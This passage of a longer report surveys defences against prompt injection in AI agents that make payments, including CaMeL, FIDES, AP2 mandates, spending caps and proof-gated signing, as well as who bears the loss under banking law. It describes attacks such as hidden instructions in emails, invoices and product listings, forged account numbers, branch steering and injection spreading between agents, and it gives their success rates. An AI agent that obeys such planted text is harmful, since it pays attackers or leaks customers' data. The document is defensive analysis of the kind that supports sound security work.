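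An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reports that the rule's diagram labels every pair "Safe". Bunq's assistant needed only A and B to show a customer a false login request. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer and counts this among the less serious outcomes, but a customer who hands over a password may lose a lot of money.

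An agent with A and C could read a hostile web page and then alter a shared document. This breaks the rule only if the company counts the document store as a sensitive system, in which case the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The rule's protection therefore depends on the company identifying its sensitive systems correctly.

An agent with B and C receives no text from outsiders, but an intruder who has logged in as an employee can still misuse it. The limit to one session is also a weakness, because a false memory planted in one session can take effect in a later one, as in the MemGhost attack.

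The Rule of Two is still useful for finding agents that clearly need supervision. It doesn't show that other agents are safe, and Meta itself presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed a "dual LLM" design for more capable agents, which divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's output under a name, such as "summary 1", and the planner can use that name in a tool call without receiving the contents.

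In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The planner has the software fetch the calendar, pass it to the reader for formatting, and email the result to John's address. Because the planner never receives the calendar entries, a hostile entry can't change the address or cause a second email, but it can still change the text John receives.

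Limiting the reader's output gives the attacker less influence. To find this month's invoices among hundreds of files, the software could give each file to a separate copy of the reader that can answer only yes or no. An attacker could then get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but that file couldn't affect how the system treats any other file.

### CaMeL and the invoice in the email

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planner writes a complete program before the system reads any outside data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line, tracking where every value came from and checking a security policy before each tool call.

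For the request "pay the invoice in this email", the planner might write a program like this:

```
email   = get_selected_email()
invoice = reader(email, "find the account number and amount")
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter fetches the email and gives it to the reader, which returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the email. It also records who may read them, because a policy may need to stop private data from going to the wrong person.

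An attacker might hide an instruction in the email to make a second payment. CaMeL stops this attack without recognising it. Even if the instruction completely fools the model that reads the email, that model has no payment tool, and the program contains only one payment.

Replacing the account number is a different attack, because the program has to get an account number from somewhere. If the company has no policy on where that number may come from, the interpreter will run the program as written and pay the attacker.

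Suppose instead that the company allows payments only to account numbers supplied by the user or taken from its approved supplier list. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter checks the account number's label, which shows that the number came from the email, and blocks the call to the payment tool. The check works even if the email contains no instructions and looks exactly like a real invoice.

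The same policy also blocks a genuine invoice, because its account number came from an email too. The user can confirm the number, preferably after checking it against a source other than that email, or the program can look up the number stored for the supplier. If the supplier's name also comes from the email, an attacker could cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to their own account unless they were already a stored supplier. The user can prevent this by naming the supplier in the request. The amount still comes from the invoice, so the company also has to decide how large a payment it will allow on that basis.

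### FIDES and its rule

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels data for both trustworthiness and secrecy. Its trust label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and anything made from both kinds of data is labeled U.

The more detailed form of the secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, because the summary's label is the intersection of the two files' labels.

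The software checks these labels before it calls a tool. Let t(f) be the trust label of the decision to call tool f, and t(a₁) to t(aₙ) the labels of the values passed to it. A strict rule for an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, is:

t(f) = t(a₁) = … = t(aₙ) = T

For a tool that sends data to a set of recipients R, where S is the set of people who may read that data, the condition is:

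R ⊆ S

Everyone who receives the data must already have permission to read it. This condition stops a deceived agent from sending a confidential file to a stranger, though the agent could still send a misleading message.

A company can relax the trust rule for particular values. It might require a trusted recipient for a message but let the message contain a summary of untrusted web pages. For payments, it could require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted amount.

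FIDES gives a tool's result the combined label of everything that went into the call. A lookup that uses a name from the email therefore returns a supplier account number labelled U (untrusted), which fails the strict rule. The company would have to write an exception for numbers on its approved list.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner chooses one action at a time and can use trusted results from earlier steps. The software hides untrusted results from the planner. The planner can open a hidden result, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks later calls that require a trusted decision.

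FIDES can avoid this in some cases by restricting the form of the reader's answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The reader first gives the planner a yes or no on whether the emails contain a request. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a hidden value, and the planner passes that value to the calendar tool. A hostile email could cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction to send mail.

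### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In the table, "variable passing" is a simpler design that hides every tool result from the planner and has no reader. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

| Design | Policy checks | Successful injections | Bank tasks completed | Average tasks completed, four workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
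| Ordinary agent | No | 152 | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent | Yes | 0 | 37.5% | 41.9% |
| Variable passing | No | 0 | 57.4% | 46.5% |
| Variable passing | Yes | 0 | 56.3% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 52.5% | 50.0% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, while the hidden results and the reader let the agent complete some tasks that the checks alone would have prevented. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Many of the simulated bank's tasks involve following instructions in a file, which the policy blocks. A better model widened FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks, from 8 percentage points more tasks completed with GPT-4o to 16 with OpenAI's o1.

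Costa and colleagues got these zeros after removing cases in which the attack only changed some text or caused an action that the policy allowed. Their policies also didn't check the values passed to tools, so the test doesn't measure protection against a forged account number. A policy that checked those values would probably also block more legitimate bill payments.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that adapt to the defence. A model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only the injection's success rate as feedback. The figures below combine results from simulated banking, messaging and travel environments.

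| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

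No attack succeeded in the simulated bank with CaMeL, whichever model it used. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini in the same bank, adaptive attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time, although the detector had stopped every fixed attack. The case for CaMeL is weaker with Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted most attacks. With that model, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points and the share of tasks completed by about 30 percentage points.

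Other designs lose less function. Several of the same researchers developed ROPE, which allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of tasks, more than twice as many as CaMeL, but 4.4% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, none of them in the bank.

The loss of function seems to shrink with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had fixed its program before the contents of the data were known. CaMeL can only follow the paths already in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected.

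In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences based on filters or extra instructions, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

### Fewer requests for approval

Many companies would not let an unprotected agent act alone, so comparing these designs with such an agent may overstate their drawbacks. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads data by itself but asks the user to approve other tool calls. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often a secure agent needs a person in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

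Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the policies and is designed to avoid actions that would break them. The figures below are for OpenAI's o3-mini in AgentDojo and include approvals only from tasks that the agent completed.

| Agent | Total approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
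| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Fewer requests may also make users less likely to approve them out of habit.

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the email contains an eleventh job that the user overlooks, that one endorsement may also let the agent carry it out. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would always notice and reject an attack, so their results don't measure this risk.

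On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval, while attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. The legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither required reading untrusted text. An assistant that handles bills would have to ask for approval more often.

### What an attacker can still do

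An attacker can still put false information into an answer. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, a hostile email can make the model that reads them omit the other two or invent a deadline. The planner's actions remain correct, and the software delivers the false summary to the right person. If the user then acts on the summary by making a payment by hand, the system's payment policy can't prevent it.

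Untrusted data can also influence which permitted action the agent takes. Suppose a program books a hotel if its rating is above 4 and otherwise looks for another. In an attack researchers call branch steering, an attacker who can change the rating can choose between those outcomes without adding an instruction.

This is a serious weakness in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner writes a long program with alternatives for situations such as a missing button or a cookie notice. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click it because the program included a step for closing such notices.

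Policies are hard to write for these agents because the same click function can close a notice, delete a file or open a hostile site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model to check the reader's answer, but they also designed attacks to get around both checks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested 74 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 67 against an ordinary agent and in 65 against one based on CaMeL, so separating the planner from the reader gave almost no protection against this kind of attack. The planner was GPT-5, but the reader was a small model with about 7 billion parameters, and a better reader might have resisted more.

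Some tasks require the agent to follow untrusted text. Ma and colleagues distinguish a request such as "pay the bill in this file", where the user chooses the action and the file supplies the details, from "follow the instructions in the landlord's notice", where the file also determines the action. When no defence was used, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 79.2% of cases when the text determined the action and 32.3% when the user specified everything. A strict system has to refuse a task in which the text determines the action, or ask a person, because it cannot distinguish the landlord's instructions from an attacker's.

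The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked for a summary to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker's instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

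The researchers fixed this by sending instructions between agents separately from untrusted data and keeping the labels attached to the data. Across five models, each tested on 949 cases, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but because the attacks came from a fixed test, its result is weaker evidence of security than a design that keeps hostile text away from the planner.

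An agent's choice of actions may still leak a little confidential data. FIDES tracks data that an agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. It would therefore not fully prevent an attack like the earlier example, in which an agent reveals a login code by opening numbered links in a particular order.

### Writing the labels and policies

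These guarantees depend on people writing correct labels and policies. Suppose a company labels everything in its "approved invoices" folder as trusted because only employees can put files there. If an employee saves an email attachment to the folder without checking it, an attacker's account number in that attachment will also be labeled as trusted. The software will then allow a payment to the attacker because it complies with the policy.

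Costa and colleagues could label AgentDojo's data easily because the test includes a list of attacks. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack used it. A bank has no such list, so its staff would have to work out who can influence each field, including merchant names, payment references and uploaded bills. If they label too much as untrusted, customers will face unnecessary refusals and requests for approval.

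Some fields are hard to classify as trusted or untrusted. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES based its decision on the transactions' dates and amounts, which had trusted labels, and changed the password. The bank records amounts accurately, but an outsider can choose how much to send. That choice can influence what the agent does, even though an amount can't contain a hidden instruction.

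CaMeL also requires developers to describe the exact format of each tool's output in advance, because its planner writes its program before it has any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools, but a large company that often adds or changes tools would have to keep updating the descriptions and policies.

The software that tracks labels can contain mistakes too. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes misses an indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a payment's status to "approved" and changes it to "on hold" only if an email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the status stays "approved". The email has still influenced the status, but the interpreter may label the status as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python makes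 such errors harder to rule out, and suggests a programming language designed for checking how information flows.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES protects against a dishonest user or a malicious tool, because both treat the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted. The bank still needs the server checks that stop one customer from reading another's records, and it has to control which tools its staff connect.

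### Isolating the agent from the rest of the system

A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to an agent. The operating system or a separate machine enforces these restrictions, so they still apply if the model is deceived or the software that enforces the agent's own policies has a fault.

A bank could run the reader in a sandbox with no internet access, no passwords and only the document it needs to process. The planner could run separately and send every payment request through software that checks it against the policy. The payment system would accept requests only from that software, so a fault elsewhere in the agent wouldn't let an attacker bypass the check.

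Sophos, a security company, describes several sandboxes that agents already use. OpenClaw, the open-source agent, can run its tools in a separate container for each session. Users have to turn this sandbox on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, the container is not a perfect security boundary. Another program, nono, blocks access to sensitive files when an agent starts and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory.

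The bank also has to control outgoing connections. The sandbox can restrict them to a list of approved addresses, though the Copilot flaws exposed gaps in this approach. If the agent's job includes sending email, the sandbox also has to allow connections to the mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that an injected instruction could then make the agent send confidential data in a plausible email. The sandbox wouldn't block the email because the connection is permitted, so the bank still needs to check each email's contents and recipients.

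## Controls at the point of payment, and who bears the loss

Before money leaves an account, an agent's order usually passes through software that the model doesn't control, such as the company's payment system, a wallet or a bank's system. That software can refuse an order that breaks a fixed rule, even if an attacker has misled the agent. If a fraudulent payment still goes through, the customer, the bank, the seller or the agent's maker must bear the loss. Legislators wrote most of the rules on this for payments that people make themselves.

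### Caps, approved payees and delays

A spending cap limits the loss even if nothing detects the attack. If a company lets its purchasing agent spend $500 per payment and $2,000 a day, an attacker in full control of the agent can steal at most $2,000 a day. If the company takes three days to notice, it loses up to $6,000. The limit per payment would do little by itself, because the agent could make a hundred payments of $500.

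The software has to count spending across every copy of the agent, because ten copies with separate daily allowances of $2,000 could spend $20,000 a day. The cap also has to be close to normal spending, which is difficult if spending varies. An agent might spend $300 on most days and $8,000 on the day it renews the company's software licences. A permanent cap of $8,000 would let an attacker spend far more than the agent usually needs, so the company would do better to keep a low cap and have a person approve the renewal.

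A list of approved payees limits the agent to accounts that somebody has already checked, so a forged invoice can't get it to pay a new one. The attacker then has to get an account onto the list. To prevent this, the agent must not be able to edit the list, and employees should confirm a supplier's new bank details through a phone number they already have, not one printed on the invoice. The list doesn't stop the agent from overpaying a dishonest supplier or paying an honest one twice. It also suits a shopping agent poorly, because the agent's job includes finding new sellers.

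Delaying a payment gives people time to cancel it. A bank might hold the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours and notify the account's owner. The delay is most useful for payments that nobody can reverse, such as the transfer from Grok's wallet, but only if somebody reads the notice. Delays make an agent useless for some purchases, such as concert tickets that sell out in minutes. A company can reduce the inconvenience by holding only large payments or payments to new accounts.

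These controls are easier than CaMeL to add to an existing system because they don't require software to track where each value came from. But they are cruder, and a false invoice from an approved supplier for an amount below the cap passes all of them.

### Confirming the exact payee and amount

Asking the user to approve a payment offers little protection if the agent can change the payment afterwards. For example, the user might approve €48 for a grocer, and the agent might then submit €480 for someone else.

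The EU's "dynamic linking" rule ties a customer's approval of a payment to a specific amount and payee. It is part of the security standards under PSD2, the EU's 2015 directive on payment services, and applies to most electronic payments that customers make remotely. The bank has to show the customer the amount and payee. When the customer confirms, for example with a fingerprint in the banking app, the app produces a code that is valid only for those details. The bank checks the code against the order it is about to carry out. If the amount or payee has changed, the code no longer matches and the bank must refuse the payment.

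Dynamic linking protects a payment from changes after the customer has approved it, but not from deception beforehand. If a forged invoice has given the agent the wrong account number, the customer sees that number on the confirmation screen and may approve it, because few people remember their suppliers' account numbers. The bank can help by checking whether the payee's name on the order matches the account holder's name.

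The rule also assumes that the customer is there to confirm the payment. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes when the price falls below $100 doesn't yet know the exact amount and may be asleep when the agent buys them.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents, including those made while the user is away. Its main component is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

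*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026), a security study of AP2, describes the three mandates in the protocol's original version. PayPal, one of the companies supporting AP2, explains why both the merchant and the user sign the cart.

| Original mandate | Who signs | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user | What the user wanted the agent to buy, and on what conditions |
| Cart | The merchant and the user | That the merchant will supply these items at this price, and that the user approved them |
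| Payment | The user | That the user authorised the payment for this purchase |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version, which has only two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be "open", with limits for a future purchase, or "closed", applying to one particular purchase. The open mandates serve much of the purpose of the old intent mandate.

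The shoe purchase would work roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that specify the shoes, the permitted shops, the budget and an expiry time. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The user reads and approves these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. The user's approval produces the signed open mandates.
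3. The price falls to $95. The shop sends the agent a signed record of the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, so nobody can attach the payment to a different purchase.
5. The shop checks the purchase against the limits in the open Checkout Mandate. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, checks the Payment Mandate before it releases them.
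6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign the closed mandates themselves, so the agent doesn't need open ones.

The checks in step 5 apply even if the model has been misled. If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to try to buy from another shop or spend $140, the purchase breaks the signed limits and is rejected. Ordinary software must run these checks, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to deal with customers. It must also reject a mandate containing any type of limit it doesn't recognise.

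The protection is weaker in step 1 because AP2 doesn't cover how the agent decides what to put in the draft. If hostile text has already reached the agent, the draft may list the attacker's shop, and the user has to notice the error. The user's approval constrains the agent only if the agent can't access the channel that carries it, so AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent's provider to keep the agent away from the provider's signing key.

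AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. This duty falls on the agent, the participant most exposed to hostile text. A cautious wallet provider would keep its own count of purchases under each mandate and refuse a second.

Google has donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as the starting point for its own specifications. AP2 is therefore still under development, and shops and payment companies may end up using a different version.

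### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

Debi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could influence an AP2 purchase without forging a signature. They built a shopping system from four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant's products, payment processing and the user's stored details. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every product-ranking trial, the user asked for new basketball shoes for outdoor use.

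In ten trials without an attack, the system recommended suitable products. The researchers then acted as a dishonest merchant and hid an instruction in a product's description to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials with the hidden instruction. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the instruction affected the ranking.

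Every signature in such a purchase would be valid, because the merchant does offer the shoes at the stated price and the user does approve them. The mandates prove that nobody changed the purchase after approval, but they don't show why the agent recommended it.

The study measured rankings, not completed purchases. A user who is present has to approve the cart, and some would notice the wrong brand. When the user is away, their only protection is the limits they signed earlier. If those limits name a particular shoe and shop, the planted text can't substitute another product. If they allow any outdoor basketball shoes below $100, the attacker can sell the user a poor pair for $99. The budget caps the loss at that amount. Tighter limits would give more protection but leave the agent less of the shopping to do.

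In a second attack, the researchers played a dishonest user and asked for another customer's stored details. The system exposed the details in two of ten trials and made partial attempts to fetch them in three more. In one failure, it accepted an identity the user had typed and retrieved that person's data without checking again. As in the example of Ana and Ben, the server should take the customer's identity from the login session. Mandates don't prevent this attack, because the attacker can read the data without buying anything.

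The rates are very uncertain because there were so few trials. If the trials were independent, two exposures in ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and ten successes in ten with any rate above about 69%. The researchers tested one model from 2025 with attacks they wrote by hand, which a newer model might resist. The results are still good evidence that valid signatures don't protect the agent's choice, since that follows from how the protocol works.

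### Proof-gated signing

Agents that manage cryptocurrency have a further problem, because the result of a transaction can change after somebody has checked it. Suppose an agent is about to exchange $10,000 of digital dollars for ether, another cryptocurrency. A simulation correctly shows that, at the current fee, the wallet would receive ether worth $9,900. Before the exchange takes place, an attacker who controls the trading contract raises the fee, and the wallet receives almost nothing.

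*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a guard that sits between the agent and the wallet's signing key. The guard simulates each transaction and checks it against the owner's policy. If the transaction passes, the guard attaches conditions, such as the least ether the wallet must receive. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks the conditions in a single step. If any condition fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, and the owner loses only the processing fee.

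The main rule limits how much value may disappear in one transaction. Let V be the value leaving the wallet and L the part of it that doesn't come back as something else of value. Both exclude payments to approved payees. With the settings in Ghosh's tests, the guard requires:

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

The total loss in a session must also stay within $5,000. For an exchange of $10,000, the allowed loss is 0.03 × $10,000 + $25 = $325.

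| What the wallet would receive for $10,000 | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ether worth $9,900 | $100 | Allow |
| Ether worth $9,600 | $400 | Refuse |
| Ether worth $100, from a fake exchange | $9,900 | Refuse |

The guard also allows for uncertain prices by assuming that each could be 0.5% higher or lower than reported, and it normally lets the wallet receive up to 1% less than in the simulation. In the worst case for the first row, the digital dollars are worth $10,050 and the ether $9,752. The loss of $298 is below the limit for that case, $326.50, so the guard still allows the exchange. The guard uses a solver, a program that searches for any combination of prices and results that would break the rule, and signs only if there is none.

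A payment to an approved payee doesn't count as a loss, but each payee has a cap. In the tests, the caps were $20,000 for one payee and $10,000 for the other. The wallet also checks that the payee receives the full amount. The guard refuses a direct payment of any size to a personal wallet that isn't on the approved list.

The session budget deals with attackers who stay within the limit for each transaction. If a dishonest exchange takes 1.8% of each $10,000 trade, the wallet loses $180 per trade, well below the $325 limit. After 27 trades, the wallet has lost $4,860. The next would bring the total to $5,040, so the guard refuses it. The budget resets each session, so an owner would also need a daily or weekly cap to stop an attacker who spreads the theft over several sessions.

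Ghosh tested the guard in 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them attacks and 120 honest tasks. The simulated wallet held about $1.85 million.

| Defence | Attacks prevented | Honest tasks completed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
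| Proof-gated signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Most of the improvement came from the final conditions. In 50 of the attacks, the attacker acted between the check and the transaction. Simulation and a policy check stopped none of these, but under proof-gated signing they gained the attacker nothing. The nine attacks that proof-gated signing failed to prevent were all slow drains like the one above. The session budget limited the loss from each to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a defence. An owner who couldn't afford to lose nearly $5,000 would need a smaller budget.

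Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review transactions in a sample containing 60 attacks. The model prevented 58.3% of them and the guard 93.3%. Showing the model the simulation results made it better at detecting a fake exchange but worse at detecting a contract that the attacker would change later. It approved that attack in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it, because the results looked harmless. However, the model detected some risky settings before any damage occurred, which the guard isn't designed to do, so an owner could sensibly use both.

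The guard blocks some legitimate transactions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each, and 183 of the 200 went through. The $5,000 session budget blocked nine of the other 17, because normal trading fees count towards it. The guard also blocks genuine transfers to another blockchain, because nothing comes back to the wallet straight away.

Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence and used simplified markets, so the 93.6% isn't an estimate of how well the guard would work against real criminals. An audit of the first draft found that the guard credited payments by the amount sent rather than the amount received, which let an attacker keep part of a payment. Ghosh fixed this, but the error shows that a proof doesn't protect against mistakes in the policy or measurements it relies on.

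A bank could copy the loss rule and the session budget, but it couldn't easily copy the all-or-nothing transaction, because a bank transfer isn't cancelled automatically when the goods turn out to be worthless.

### How the law treats a deceived agent

When these controls fail, the customer's chance of a refund depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. That is hard to decide when the customer authorised the agent but not the payment.

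In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a customer reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it, their loss from unauthorised transfers is generally limited to $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. But if the customer gave another person their card or login, that person's transfers generally count as authorised, even if they go beyond the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

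The result for a deceived agent therefore depends on who "initiated" the transfer, and the wording leaves room for argument.

| Who a court decides initiated the transfer | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The customer, using the agent as a tool | Authorised, so the customer bears the loss |
| The agent's maker, to which the customer gave the login | Probably authorised, because of the exception |
| The attacker who planted the instructions | Probably unauthorised, so the bank refunds most of the loss |

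A bank can argue that the customer chose to share the login. The customer can answer that they gave the attacker nothing, and that an agent isn't a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the word as a human being or an organisation. Regulation E also protects a customer whose login a thief obtains by fraud, but that protection may not apply when an attacker plants text in an invoice, because the attacker never obtains the login. Businesses cannot rely on Regulation E, because it covers only accounts for personal or household use.

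Under PSD2 and the similar UK rules, a bank generally has to refund a payment quickly if the payer didn't consent to it in the way agreed with the bank. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, and can lose more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that somebody used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

Dynamic linking can therefore weaken a customer's case. Someone who confirmed the exact payee and amount will find it hard to argue that they didn't consent, even if an attacker misled the agent that proposed the payment. If the agent paid by itself and the bank never asked for strong authentication, the customer has a much better case.

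The UK also protects some authorised payments. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. This should help a customer who makes a transfer because an assistant gave a false answer. It applies less clearly if the attacker deceived only the agent and the customer never saw the payment, because the scheme is for people who were themselves deceived.

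None of these laws makes the agent itself responsible. Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payments between agents, treats a person or an institution as the legal principal even when software carries out the action. The dispute over who bears the loss is therefore between the customer, the bank, the seller and the companies that built and ran the agent.

### Banks put the loss on customers

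Banks began to raise the problem publicly before many customers had lost money this way. Two industry leaders warned at an American Banker conference in June 2026 that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026). For example, a bank may check for an unfamiliar device or unusual typing, and an honest customer's agent could trigger both checks.

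In September, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) published a joint warning about shopping agents. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that the banks found customers keen on the technology but unsure who would protect them if something went wrong. The banks warned that agents might type a customer's card details directly into websites or steer the customer towards payment methods with weaker protection. They proposed that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a purchase, explain how agents make decisions and safeguard customers' data.

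Disclosure would help banks, since a bank that knows an agent is involved can apply a lower cap or ask for confirmation. Banks also have a commercial interest in how agents pay. If agents steer shoppers towards payment methods other than cards, customers lose protection and the banks that issue cards lose income.

By October, large American banks were finding agents they had not vetted inside customers' accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, a reporter said many customers had given an agent their username and password. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some agents had also attempted transactions that breached bank policy. The reports don't establish that attackers had misled these agents. Most may have been doing what their owners wanted, which makes them hard to distinguish from agents obeying someone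 else.

Wells Fargo responded by changing its terms. Since 24 November, its online banking customers have been responsible for what outside AI agents do in their accounts, including the agents' mistakes, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid. Several other large American banks had also recently tightened their terms. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the clause, under which the bank treats an agent's instructions as "authorized directly by you" and doesn't check them any further. That section of the terms applies to third-party agents, so it doesn't cover an attack on an assistant the bank provides.

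The clause is meant to settle the question that Regulation E leaves open. Its effect on consumers may be limited, because a bank's agreement can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the US law behind Regulation E. If a court decides that the attacker initiated a transfer, the bank can't make it authorised by calling it that in the contract. The clause could still discourage customers from claiming, and could matter more to business customers, who don't have those rights.

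Banks have a reasonable argument for such terms. They didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it and may not know what the customer told it to do. A bank that had to refund every mistake would in effect insure other companies' products. But customers can't inspect the agent either, and a bank can see patterns across millions of accounts that no customer can see. A contract between a bank and its customer also puts none of the loss on the agent's maker, which is better placed than either to train the agent to resist hidden instructions.

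California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026).

Google has a stake in who bears the loss because it makes agents and originally developed AP2. The protocol's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network as parties that could be accountable for a bad purchase, but it doesn't choose between them. The protocol's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide. This is a defensible role for a technical standard, though it leaves open how much an agent's maker should pay when its product follows a stranger's instructions.

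### What the records can prove

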